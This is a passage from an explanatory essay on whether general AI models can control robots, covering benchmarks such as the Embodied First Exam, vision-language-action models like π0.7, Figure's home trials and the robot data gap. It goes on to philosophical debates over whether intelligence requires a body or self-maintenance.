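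In HomeBody, however, Astra chose from a library of skills, such as walking to a place, picking something up and opening a drawer, and these skills, rather than Astra itself, controlled the robot's movements. The project therefore shows that a general model can remember a room and organise a job across it, which the models in July failed to do in the office corridors. It doesn't show that the model can control hand movements skilfully. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) adds that the videos are heavily sped up, and that the robot did none of the rummaging that ordinary tidying involves.

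In simulation, models with more direct control of the same kind of humanoid did well on some tasks and badly on others. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes ten tasks. Models could practise each one five times, keeping only their notes and code. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and always played the right melody on a toy piano. Every model could walk the robot to a goal, which is a different test from getting up off the floor. But in 90 attempts, the models put only five dishes in a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

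### The Embodied First Exam

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from November, is the broadest test so far. It has 1,156 tasks for 47 kinds of simulated robot, including arms, hands with fingers, humanoids and flying robots. The researchers wrote 411 of the tasks and adapted the rest from existing benchmarks. The agents were language models that could write and run code, and they chose whether to control the robot directly, write a program or train a policy.

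The exam has three settings, which share the same tasks and differ in what the agent can know and undo:

- In the Standard setting, the agent has only the robot's sensors, including cameras that measure depth. It usually can't start again after a mistake, but the simulated world waits while it thinks.
- In the Realtime setting, the world keeps moving while the agent thinks.
- In the Privileged setting, the agent can read the exact state of the whole simulation and start again as often as it likes. It then hands in a series of movements or a program, which the examiners run.

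Wang and colleagues tested eight agents on 456 of the harder tasks. In the Standard setting, Astra solved 34 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon solved 24 per cent. The other five solved between 2 and 10 per cent. Of the 391 tasks available in both settings, Astra solved 30 per cent in the Standard setting and 77 per cent in the Privileged one.

Wang and colleagues left out tasks that they thought easy, and most of those that a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, had already solved, so these percentages don't measure the share of all robot tasks that Astra can do. Excluding the tasks Luna had solved may also have put Astra at a disadvantage, because the two models belong to the same family. Each agent had one attempt at each test, so luck may explain some of the differences between agents. The results also depended on the software around the model, with Astra solving 34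 per cent of the tasks using OpenAI's coding program and 22 per cent using Anthropic's. All the tests took place in simulation, where robot arms don't sag and cameras don't shift out of position.

### Seeing, fitting and undoing

The gap between 30 and 77 per cent has several possible causes. To separate them, Wang and colleagues had Astra repeat the 391 tasks with some of the missing advantages restored:

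| What Astra had | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited resets | 53% |
| Sensors, exact state and resets | 68% |
| The full Privileged setting | 77% |

Agents that were told exactly where everything was solved 17 per cent more of the tasks, so poor perception is a real obstacle. Resets helped even more. They let an agent save its progress, try the hard part, and return to the saved point if it fails. Two-thirds of Astra's successes with resets came in a run that started from a saved point. This supports the idea that physical skills are hard for machines partly because they get so few chances to practise with real objects.

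Wang and colleagues also divided the tasks into stages and had AI agents label the stage where each attempt went wrong. They called a stage precise if it needed a tight fit, an exact position or path, or contact with a moving object. A coarse stage required only something like gripping an object firmly or putting it somewhere inside a container. The failure rate was higher in the Standard setting than in the Privileged one, by 24 to 46 percentage points for each kind of precise stage and by 1 to 20 points for coarse stages. For example, the failure rate in assembling, a precise stage, rose from 34 to 80 per cent, while in placing, a coarse stage, it rose from 23 to 35.

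Better perception alone doesn't seem to solve the problem of precision. Astra had failed 91 tasks at a precise stage. It solved 19 per cent of them when it tried again, 21 per cent when it was given the exact state of every object, and 36 per cent with resets. At coarse stages, the exact state helped more, raising the share solved from 14 to 34 per cent. This fits Anthropic's earlier result with the cursor, because putting a plate on a stove mostly requires finding the plate and the stove.

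In one failed attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 had to fit the front guard onto an electric fan with a robot hand. It grasped the guard and held it against the fan, but at an angle 36 to 39 degrees off the fan's axis. The guard can only slot into place within 5 degrees, so when the agent pushed harder, the whole fan moved. To recover, the agent would have had to stop pushing, notice the angle, turn the guard by more than 30 degrees and line it up again. Although this counts as a precise stage, a person would have seen such a large error at a glance. Precision and perception are therefore not completely separate problems, even if different kinds of help work for each.

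Sometimes a camera can't provide the information a robot needs. The bowls that Leet and colleagues used had thin walls, so the robot's gripper gave nearly the same reading whether it was holding a bowl or nothing. The better models identified this problem and made up for the missing sense of touch by lifting the bowl a little and watching what happened. The weaker ones often treated the reading as a missed grasp, let go of a bowl the robot was holding, and wasted actions trying again.

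Nobody can restore a saved point on a real robot. When one of the better models scored badly in the tests by Leet and colleagues, it had usually made a mistake it couldn't undo. One model knocked an object off the table, and another bumped a safe shut before everything was inside. Opus 5.5 squeezed a pen's curved lid, which shot out of reach. Copying an expert's corrections, as in DAgger, helps little in these cases, because by then there is no correction to copy. Leet and colleagues found that models otherwise rarely got stuck. They could usually identify the next step but ran out of actions before they could finish.

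### A world that doesn't wait

In the Standard setting, the simulation paused while the agents computed their next actions, so their speed didn't matter. Fifty-four tasks also had a Realtime version, in which the simulation kept running. Astra solved 23 of these tasks in the Standard setting and 17 in Realtime. Opus 5.5 dropped from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5.

The agents coped with the time pressure mainly by having programs control the robot. Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 1,489 attempts. In the Standard setting, 61 per cent used direct control. In the Realtime setting, 97 per cent used a program, which usually read the sensors and moved the robot by itself. A program can easily make 83 decisions a second, but the model has to predict what the program will need to do.

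Walking is hard to foresee in this way. In the exam's soccer match, the agent controlled two humanoids joint by joint against a simulated opponent. In one version, agents had a graphics chip, reinforcement learning software and an example of how to train a policy. They trained a policy in 17 of 20 attempts and won four, all with a trained policy. In the other version, agents had none of these and had to write the walking program by hand. They won none of 20 attempts. Astra won 10–8 with a policy it had trained and lost 3–13 with a program it had written. The two versions differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, and this is only one task. But the results suggest that when a skill depends on fast, coordinated balance, even the best general model does better by training another network than by controlling the robot itself or describing the skill in code.

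Slow thinking also causes problems for real robots that don't need to balance. Gemini 4 Argon had the best score in the tests by Leet and colleagues, but it completed only about seven steps an hour. During the delays, the arms sometimes had to hold positions that strained their motors, and occasionally a motor overheated and ended the attempt. Astra's fastest version completed 54 steps an hour, at $4.51 each.

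Slowness doesn't always matter. Epoch AI reports that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but argues that this isn't the main barrier to using them, since a robot can work 20 hours a day and tidy a house while its owner is out. That holds for chores such as washing dishes, but not for tasks that need quick reactions, such as catching a falling patient. Zeyu Shen, a researcher at Princeton, told Williams that Astra would not take over robotics because it was too slow and didn't react enough to sudden changes. Shen also thought that a robot would need a small model on board in case its internet connection failed. Faster chips and smaller models could solve both problems without changing what the model knows, so slowness is weaker evidence than imprecision that general models lack something essential.

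### Do language and vision suffice after all?

Many people in the industry concluded from Astra that general language models can control robots, or soon will. 徐 (2026), in *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天*, reports that Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, said his biggest mistake was not believing in AI enough. He predicted that the next major GPT model might completely solve the problem of controlling bodies. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, said that when his laboratory put Astra into its own robot software, scores on all the laboratory's benchmarks reached about 99 per cent overnight. An MIT essay, *Robot-Use Agents*, says researchers used to object that language models were too slow for robots, had a poor sense of space and didn't understand physical causes well enough. It argues that these limitations are "starting to melt away".

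This is a fair description of the trend. A general model can move an arm well enough to be worth comparing with specialised systems. Astra also beat many policies trained on robot data, which would be very surprising if physical skill could come only from a body.

But GPT-5.5 also handles language and images, and it succeeded in only 0.9 per cent of the RoboDojo trials, while Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent with the same controls. That ability therefore can't explain the difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and presents it as the best model in the world at using a computer. Using a computer means looking at a screen, moving a pointer to the right place and checking what happened, which is not so different from moving a gripper. Williams points out that Astra was also strikingly good at building three-dimensional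 models of objects such as a car's transmission. In ARC-AGI-3, it had already worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting in them.

"Language and vision suffice" can therefore be a claim about a model's inputs and outputs or about its training. The first claim has become much more plausible, because Astra controlled robots using only pictures and text as input and text as output, without a sense of touch or any new kind of output. The second claim is that a model could learn all this by predicting text and images. Astra's success doesn't support that, because Astra was also trained with reinforcement learning. Its training might also have included some recordings of robots, since Zhang and colleagues can confirm only that they added no robot training themselves.

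The results count most clearly against the view that a system must have its own body before it can act in the physical world. They are compatible with the view that it must learn by acting somewhere, even if only in software. It also remains open whether more of the same training would enable a model to manipulate objects precisely. Success on real robot arms doubled in the two months between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but no model could reliably load a dishwasher.

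In the soccer match, the winning agents couldn't control a humanoid well enough themselves, but they knew how to train a network that could. This complicates both sides' arguments. Critics can say that the skill came from practice with a simulated body, as they always thought it must. Supporters can answer that people aren't born able to play soccer either, and that a general intelligence needs to be able to learn such skills, not to have them already.

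## What do models trained on robot data add, and what still stops them?

In the RoboDojo tests, the best policy trained on robot data was more precise than GPT-6 Astra but coped much less well with unfamiliar scenes and instructions. Most such policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which engineers usually make by taking a model that already handles language and images and training it on recordings of robots at work. Training on these recordings evidently improves precision.

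### From camera image to motor command

Google DeepMind introduced vision-language-action models (VLAs) in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). Its model RT-2 represented movements as text. Engineers divided each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper goes to the left, into 256 numbered levels. RT-2 took a camera image and an instruction and output a short string of these numbers, which software turned into a movement. Because the output was text, the engineers could train the model on both robot recordings and captioned pictures from the web. RT-2 could then apply knowledge that wasn't in the robot recordings, for example by choosing a rock as an improvised hammer. But it generated the numbers one at a time, and the largest version could produce only one to three movements a second.

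π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, shows how the design has changed. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a network with about five billion adjustable values. Some four billion belong to a base that Google had already trained on language and images. Another 860 million belong to an "action expert", which produces the movements. One cycle goes like this:

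1. Up to four cameras supply images, with up to six earlier frames from each. An encoder turns them into tokens and compresses the earlier frames, so that the history takes up no more room than a single picture.
2. The base combines these tokens with the positions of the robot's joints and a written prompt. The prompt names the task and the current step, such as "peel vegetables" and "pick up the peeler".
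3. The action expert reads the base's internal values and produces a chunk of 50 commands. Most of the robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second.
4. A simple controller drives the motors towards each commanded position. After 15 or 25 commands, the robot switches to a new chunk based on newer images.

Two six-jointed arms with grippers need 14 numbers per command, or 700 per chunk, which would take too long to write one by one. The action expert produces them all together by a method called flow matching. In training, a program takes a recorded chunk *a* and blends it with random noise *z*:

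$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,z + \tau a$$

Here τ (tau) runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recorded movement. The network sees the blend, the images and the prompt, and learns to predict *a* − *z*, the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, it starts from fresh noise and follows its own prediction *v* in five steps:

$$x_{\tau+0.2} = x_\tau + 0.2\,v(x_\tau)$$

Flow matching matters when there is more than one good way to move. Suppose some recordings show an arm reaching round the left of a vase and others round the right. A network that learned a single best guess would average the two and hit the vase. With flow matching, the random starting point determines which side the arm takes, and all 50 commands fit that choice. The remedies for compounding error that Simchowitz and colleagues found also include committing to several actions at once and choosing at random among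 plausible ones. But the robot can't react to anything new until the next chunk of commands, a wait of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds plus computing time. That is fast enough for folding a shirt but not for catching a cup.

π0.7 also has a slower layer above it. One model chooses the next step in words, and another, with 14 billion values, draws what the cameras should see when the step is done. The system redraws these pictures when the step changes or after four seconds. Many robots pair a slow planner with a fast controller in this way, because the next step in cleaning a kitchen stays the same for many seconds, while the right position for the fingers changes all the time. Running the two side by side means that the arms don't have to wait for the larger models.

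Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on clumsy and failed attempts as well as good demonstrations. They labelled each recording with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. The labels let the model learn what happens after a mistake without learning to make it. In a test on laundry, adding poorer recordings could make a model trained without labels worse, while a model trained with labels kept improving.

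### Predicting the video first

A VLA chooses a movement from the current image. A world action model predicts how the scene will look as the task proceeds and works out which movements would produce those changes. Roboticists call working out the movements inverse dynamics. It is easier than choosing a movement without predicted frames. For example, if the gripper is above a cup in one frame and around it in the next, the gripper must have moved down.

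This design makes better use of ordinary video. A film of someone making a bed shows how sheets fall, even though it contains no motor commands. The model needs robot data mainly to connect such changes with its own motors, as V-JEPA 2 did. π0.7 applies the idea through its goal pictures. Its training data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never back, and the pictures were critical to its success at the return task.

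Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) announces Dream-1, a world action model that the company says can control new two-armed robots without any data from them, on tasks it has had no demonstrations of. The same team's earlier model, DreamZero, performed new tasks on an unfamiliar robot after training on only 30 minutes of data from it. But the company hand-picked the runs in its Dream-1 announcement, so they don't show how often the model fails. Relying on predicted video is also an inherent limitation, because the video can look right without showing how hard the robot's fingers press.

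### How far the robots have got

Rivière and Denain (2026) rated robots on 14 tasks in February 2026 for *Where Autonomy Works*, an Epoch AI review. They assessed the best robot for each task, whatever its shape, and looked for evidence of reliability as well as impressive videos.

| Readiness | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
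| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing warehouse items; underwater inspection |

Robots do best where small errors are harmless or where people can arrange the surroundings to suit them. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain say that reliability in warehouses is above 99 per cent. They consider transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks, to be the main bottleneck. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 per cent success rate, but this shows reliability with only one kind of cloth. In most demonstrations, engineers have trained the robot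 for that task in that setting.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a bleaker figure for housework from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which found that robots fail about 88 per cent of household tasks. The figure appears to come from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of long household chores in simulation. If so, it doesn't measure how often robots fail in real homes, and it probably reflects how hard it is to complete many steps in a row more than how hard each step is.

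In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson demonstrated 15 chores as a test for robots, which he called the "Humanoid Olympic Games". They included turning a sock inside out and unlocking a door with a key. Holson expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest ones. Physical Intelligence's robots completed 11 of the 15 within about three months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

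These were company demonstrations, but Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) is fairly frank about their limits. The robots succeeded in 52 per cent of attempts on average, after less than nine hours of new recordings for most tasks. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary language-and-vision model with no earlier robot training, and it never succeeded at any task. Physical Intelligence concludes that large-scale robot training is essential for this result. That is fair for a model that has to learn motor commands from a few hours of recordings, but it doesn't hold for every model and task, because Astra has since controlled robots in another way.

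π0.7 needed no extra training for many of its tasks. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90 per cent on tasks from its training and fall to between 60 and 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. Putting a sweet potato in an air fryer was too long a job to do from a single instruction. But when a person talked the robot through it, with instructions such as "open the air fryer", it could follow them. The team then trained the planner on these spoken instructions, and the robot did about as well without the coach. Nobody had to record a single new arm movement. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be sure which tasks were really new, because similar movements may be hidden somewhere in so much data.

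### Thirty strangers' homes

In September 2026 Brett Adcock, the chief executive of the robot maker Figure, said that the company had tested transfer on a larger scale by renting 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and setting its humanoid to work in them without any new training (Adcock, 2026). The robot's model, Helix 2.5, had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (爱范儿, 2026) reports that it succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent.

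腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, drawing on Figure's own account, reports that the robot had to collect all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test. A trial also counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Figure called the test "zero-shot" because the homes and objects were new to the robot, but it had already learned all three chores from data collected elsewhere.

Figure also trained a second model with the same design and the same recordings of the chores, but without Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of people doing everyday activities. That model succeeded only 9 per cent of the time. Since nothing else differed, this is good evidence that training on recordings of people helped the robot cope with unfamiliar homes. A comparison with a model that had a language-and-vision base would be more informative. Figure's previous model had such a base, but Helix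 2.5 started from random values.

Figure ran the trial and reported its own results, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model generalises at all. If Figure's results are accurate, that denial is too strong, because a robot that only repeated memorised movements would be unlikely to succeed in over half of its trials with new beds and new toys. But three chores are a small part of housework, and the robot was slow. In one video it took more than five minutes to fold four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

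Making a robot reliable can also take much longer than getting it to work for the first time. Holson points out that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. He now expects home robots in six years at the earliest, though he used to say fifteen.

### A hundred thousand years of data

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Ken Goldberg (2025), a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, attributes the robots' continuing frequent failures to a shortage of data. He estimates that the data used to train a large vision-language model amounts to about 100,000 years of human experience. van der Hoeven, in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, explains this as the time a person would need to read it. Someone who read 240 words a minute without ever stopping would read about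 126 million words a year, or 12.6 trillion in 100,000 years. That is close to the 10 trillion tokens in LeCun's estimate for a language model.

Robotics companies have started to catch up. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on 100,000 hours of people doing tasks with hand-held grippers, which record movements without a robot. The company then added more than 7,200 hours of data from robots in real homes. But 100,000 hours is only 11.4 years, and Goldberg's figure is 100,000 years, about 8,800 times as much.

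The more of these recordings Xiaomi used, the better its robots did in unfamiliar places, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. With an average of under ten hours of demonstrations per task, the model succeeded in 75 per cent of attempts at new jobs such as packing phones and refilling a printer, compared with 40 per cent for π0.5, an older model from Physical Intelligence.

A rising curve doesn't show how much data would be enough. Holson's impression is that each step towards generalisation takes about ten times as much data as the one before. Xiaomi's 100,000 hours are nearly four such steps short of Goldberg's 100,000 years. Figure claims that Index is growing by about 35 minutes of human experience every second. At that rate, it would match Xiaomi's total in two days but take 48 years to reach Goldberg's.

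It isn't clear that robots need anything like that total, because an hour of reading and an hour of movement aren't comparable. Goldberg's reader reads 14,400 words an hour. A robot at 50 commands a second produces 180,000 commands in that time, but each is nearly the same as the last. Variety also matters more than hours alone. When Ai and colleagues left out the most varied fifth of their robot data, π0.7 did significantly worse on new tasks than when they left out a random fifth. On the RoboDojo benchmark, Xiaomi's model set a record of 13.9 per cent in July. Astra beat it in September with no further training on robots, so some of what robots need can evidently come from other kinds of data.

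In the abstract of a talk at NYU, Goldberg suggests using conventional engineering to make robots good enough for commercial work, so that they can collect data on the job, rather than waiting for 100,000 years of recordings. Waymo's history suggests that this can work but can take fifteen years.

### Fingertips

In his 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that video is the wrong kind of data for learning dexterity, so more of it won't help. He points out that when machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, engineers already had good ways to record what people need from each. Telephones keep the parts of a voice that listeners use, cameras keep the layout of a scene, and writing keeps the words. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

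Human dexterity depends heavily on touch. The hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it. Normally this takes her seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, then fumbles with it, and takes four times as long. Brooks concludes that companies such as Figure and Tesla, which train humanoids on video of people's hands, won't get dexterous robots that way. He calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades.

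The videos support a weaker conclusion than his. Losing the feeling in her fingertips made the woman slow and clumsy, but she still lit the match. But she could still feel the rest of her hand and the effort of her muscles, and she had learned to handle small objects when she had full sensation.

Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensors, yet they put a key in a lock and spread peanut butter on bread. Holson, who works with Brooks, had chosen these tasks because he thought they required a sense of force. He now says he "wildly underestimated" what vision can do. The robots have cameras on their wrists, close to the fingers. When a knife presses on bread, the camera records the blade moving and the bread compressing, which gives the model an indirect measure of force.

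This refutes the claim that a robot needs touch to use a key, but not Brooks's broader claim about dexterity. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. The robot was also about five times slower than a person, and nobody showed it opening a different lock. Helix 2.5 coped with unfamiliar objects, but mostly in chores that need little touch. Holson had already pointed out, in a passage that Brooks quotes with approval, that a robot can fold towels without a sense of touch and with errors of one to three centimetres.

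Some roboticists think the missing ingredient is force more generally. For over 40 years, engineers have been able to make a robot arm behave as if it were on a spring, so it can press a marker against a whiteboard without crushing the tip. But this takes detailed knowledge of the robot and the task, and today's VLAs mostly learn positions rather than forces. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that her team was surprised by how much it could achieve with positions alone, but she thinks even an internet's worth of position data probably wouldn't be enough.

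Touch and force may matter most when a robot works fast. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares a robot's task to pushing a chair with a car. A driver who goes slowly enough only has to steer accurately, and the force hardly matters. This fits the numbed woman, who needed more time, and the robots, which work slowly. It suggests that vision could be enough for much of the housework that can be done slowly, but that fast work and delicate objects will need more than vision.

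### A person at the controls

Researchers can test whether a robot's body limits what it can do by comparing its performance with that of a person controlling the same machine, as Byrnes's definition of AGI suggests. The MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake told Quanta Magazine that today's hardware is "incredibly capable" under human control, and that people who blame the hardware are making excuses.

Teleoperation also tests the touch explanation. Operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, so a good enough controller could also rely mainly on sight to do any task they can. But operators can guess the weight of a full pan from its appearance because they have lifted pans before. Their success shows that a robot can perform these tasks without fingertip sensors, but it leaves open whether a system could learn the skill without them.

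Ai and colleagues made this comparison with ten of their most experienced operators, who had driven robots for 375 hours on average. The operators had to fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms that none of them had used for folding before. π0.7 had learned to fold on smaller arms, and no one had collected laundry data for it on the large ones. The operators succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and π0.7 succeeded 80 per cent. People using the small arms had usually tilted the gripper to grasp the cloth, but on the large arms π0.7 grasped it from straight above, which suits them better.

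On this task, then, the software was already about as good as a person operating the robot remotely. An adult folding a shirt by hand would almost never fail, so most of the operators' failures presumably came from the unfamiliar arms and the remote controls. Other failures plainly come from the robot's body, and better software wouldn't fix them. Physical Intelligence's robot couldn't turn a dress shirt's sleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

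For most household chores, however, robot hardware seems to be better than the models that control it. Roboticists disagree about how to improve those models. Tedrake wants much more data and much larger models, as with chatbots. Frank Park, who wrote a standard textbook on robotics, thinks VLAs are "doomed to fail" and wants models that learn about force and acceleration from the start. Figure's comparison supports Tedrake's view for now, since changing only the training data raised the success rate from 9 to 56 per cent. Nobody has tested the kind of model Park wants at a similar scale.

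### Does moving a body improve thinking?

If intelligence grows out of acting in the physical world, training a model on robot data should improve its reasoning, at least about space, causes and plans, as well as its control of robots. A fair test would be to train one copy of a model on robot data and another on an equal amount of other data, then compare them on problems that involve no robot. The experiments on π0.7 and Helix 2.5 measure only how well robots do their tasks.

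The closest thing to a test gives the idea little support. In 2023 Google researchers built PaLM-E by training language models of several sizes on images and robot tasks, then retested them on ordinary language tasks. The smallest model lost 87 per cent of its score on generating text, and the largest lost 4 per cent. The training mixed robot data with other images, so the robot data may not have caused the losses. But ChatVLA (2025) also found that robot training damaged a model's ability to answer questions about pictures, although further training on pictures and text could restore much of that ability.

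Engineers therefore tend to protect a model's general knowledge from its robot training. RT-2's developers kept web data in the mix, and Ai and colleagues use "knowledge insulation", which prevents errors in the action expert from changing the language-and-vision base. The base still learns from robot data in another form, but these precautions suggest that learning to move doesn't reliably improve a model's general intelligence.

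Supporters of embodiment can reply that robot data has never provided the right kind of experience. Most VLAs learn by copying movements that someone else chose, a little like the kitten in Held and Hein's gondola. The datasets are also small, and even Xiaomi's is shorter than a human childhood. Both points are reasonable, and they leave open whether a robot that explored for years on its own initiative would learn to think better. So far, though, the clearest benefits have come from other training improving robot control. RT-2 had learned from the web that a rock could serve as a hammer, and Astra became good at controlling robots after its developers had trained it mainly for other work.

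## Must an intelligent system maintain and repair itself?

Some philosophers think that even a robot that explored for years on its own initiative would be limited, because nothing it learned would matter to it. A robot that drops a plate, for example, loses nothing. In their view, intelligence grew out of the constant work living things do to stay alive, and a machine that people power and repair lacks that basis. Engineers make the more practical demand that a general intelligence be able to look after its own needs.

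### From metabolism to mattering

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in his 1966 book *The Phenomenon of Life* that an organism has to keep acting in order to exist, whereas a stone goes on existing without doing anything. An animal constantly takes in matter and gets rid of it, and dies if it stops. Jonas thought this gave even the simplest organism a concern for its own existence.

In 1972 the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis, or self-production, for a system that continuously regenerates its own structure while responding to its surroundings. In a living cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (2026) contrasts this with a car factory, which makes cars but doesn't make more factories. Most computer programs,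 like the factory, produce something other than themselves.

Put together, these ideas give an argument about machines:

1. A living thing exists only as long as it maintains itself.
2. Some things are therefore good or bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. Sugar is good for a bacterium even if nobody cares about the bacterium.
3. Intelligence evolved because it helped living things get what was good for them and avoid what was bad.
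4. Nothing is good or bad for a machine that other people build, power and repair.
5. Such a machine therefore lacks the basis of intelligence.

Giving a machine a body doesn't settle whether it must maintain itself to be intelligent. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that robot bodies lack the vulnerability of living ones, which must keep matter and energy flowing through them. A robot left unused for a year may need only a charged battery to run again. *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* treats this kind of dependence on the environment as part of embodiment, and warns that engineers may be unable to recreate it in a machine, or to control the machine if they do.

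A data centre also needs constant power, cooling and repairs, but *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that these are the needs of the building, not of the program. When an organism's metabolism stops, its body starts to decay at once, but a computer that loses power just stops calculating. This is partly a difference in speed, since an abandoned data centre also falls apart eventually. A deeper difference is who does the maintenance. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) points out that an economy or an AI network may contain predictive models, but outside agents build and maintain them, while an organism makes and repairs its own.

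Both works are mainly about consciousness. Even if a machine without a metabolism can't be conscious, as they argue, it might still be able to solve problems. *From Maps to Metabolism* accepts that an AI system might really anticipate events.

### Could intelligence arise another way?

The history of life on Earth supports step 3, but step 5 is about what intelligence requires everywhere. Step 5 has the same weakness as the argument that a machine needs drives because animals have them. Engineers can keep whichever version of a program solves the most problems, and can replace the computer's broken chips themselves. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that uses the same history to separate life from intelligence. If intelligence evolved as a tool for staying alive, a language model's fluency is not evidence either way about whether it is alive. A tool can also take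 on a new purpose. Feathers, for example, probably kept dinosaurs warm before any dinosaurs used them to fly.

AI systems that prove new theorems depend completely on people for power and repairs. A patient on dialysis depends on a machine and nurses to do the work of the kidneys, but this dependence doesn't make the patient think less clearly. Someone who believes intelligence requires self-maintenance can reply that the patient's cells still maintain themselves. They do, but it isn't clear why proving a theorem should depend on cells maintaining themselves rather than on the signals they exchange.

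Functionalists define a mental state by the role it plays, whatever it is made of. On this view, a machine cares about something if that thing guides what the machine notices, plans and chooses. Survival is then just one possible goal, and a machine could care about curing a disease instead. People don't always put survival first either. A parent may run into a burning house to save a child.

A machine may also maintain itself to achieve another goal. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, gives the example of an AI system that manages a power grid for many years and has to stay in working order to do so. This system would have a reason to maintain itself even without a metabolism that made survival matter.

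Followers of Jonas can answer that keeping itself running is still a goal someone else gave the machine. They may be right that the machine feels nothing about it. But if it plans and acts as well as a machine that did, most of the definitions of AGI would count it as equally intelligent. Evidence for the argument would have to show that a machine performs better when it has something at stake.

### A network with something to lose

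In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building machines whose overall goal is to preserve themselves. They noted that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?" Their machines would rely on something like homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature within limits compatible with life. They suggested drawing on soft robotics, which builds machines from flexible materials. They expected the resulting machines to have an equivalent of feelings and to work better across a range of environments.

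Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested the claim about performance with a small neural network that identifies handwritten digits. They let the digits affect its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes in response to each example:

1. The network looks at a digit and names it. Digits from 5 to 9 can raise its learning rate, and digits from 0 to 4 can lower it.
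2. At regular intervals, such as every 100 digits, the network decides whether to "ingest" the current one.
3. To decide, it trains two simulated versions of itself on recent digits, one with the changed learning rate and one with the old rate.
4. It ingests the digit only if the changed version is more accurate.

Man and colleagues then repeatedly swapped the labels of two random digits, so that pictures of a 0 might suddenly count as a "nine". With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps per pass through the data, or about one for every 100 digits, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving.

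The experiment is good evidence that a network should adjust its learning rate when the rules keep changing, but weak evidence that vulnerability helps. Man and colleagues compared their network only with networks whose learning rate was fixed or drifted at random, not with standard methods for adjusting the rate. In their published algorithm, a digit's effect also depends on how the network classifies it, and the network tests the change before accepting it, so a misreading can do little direct harm. An engineer could probably get the same benefit without making the network vulnerable, by letting it test several learning rates and keep the best.

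### Two hundred engineers and a cup of coffee

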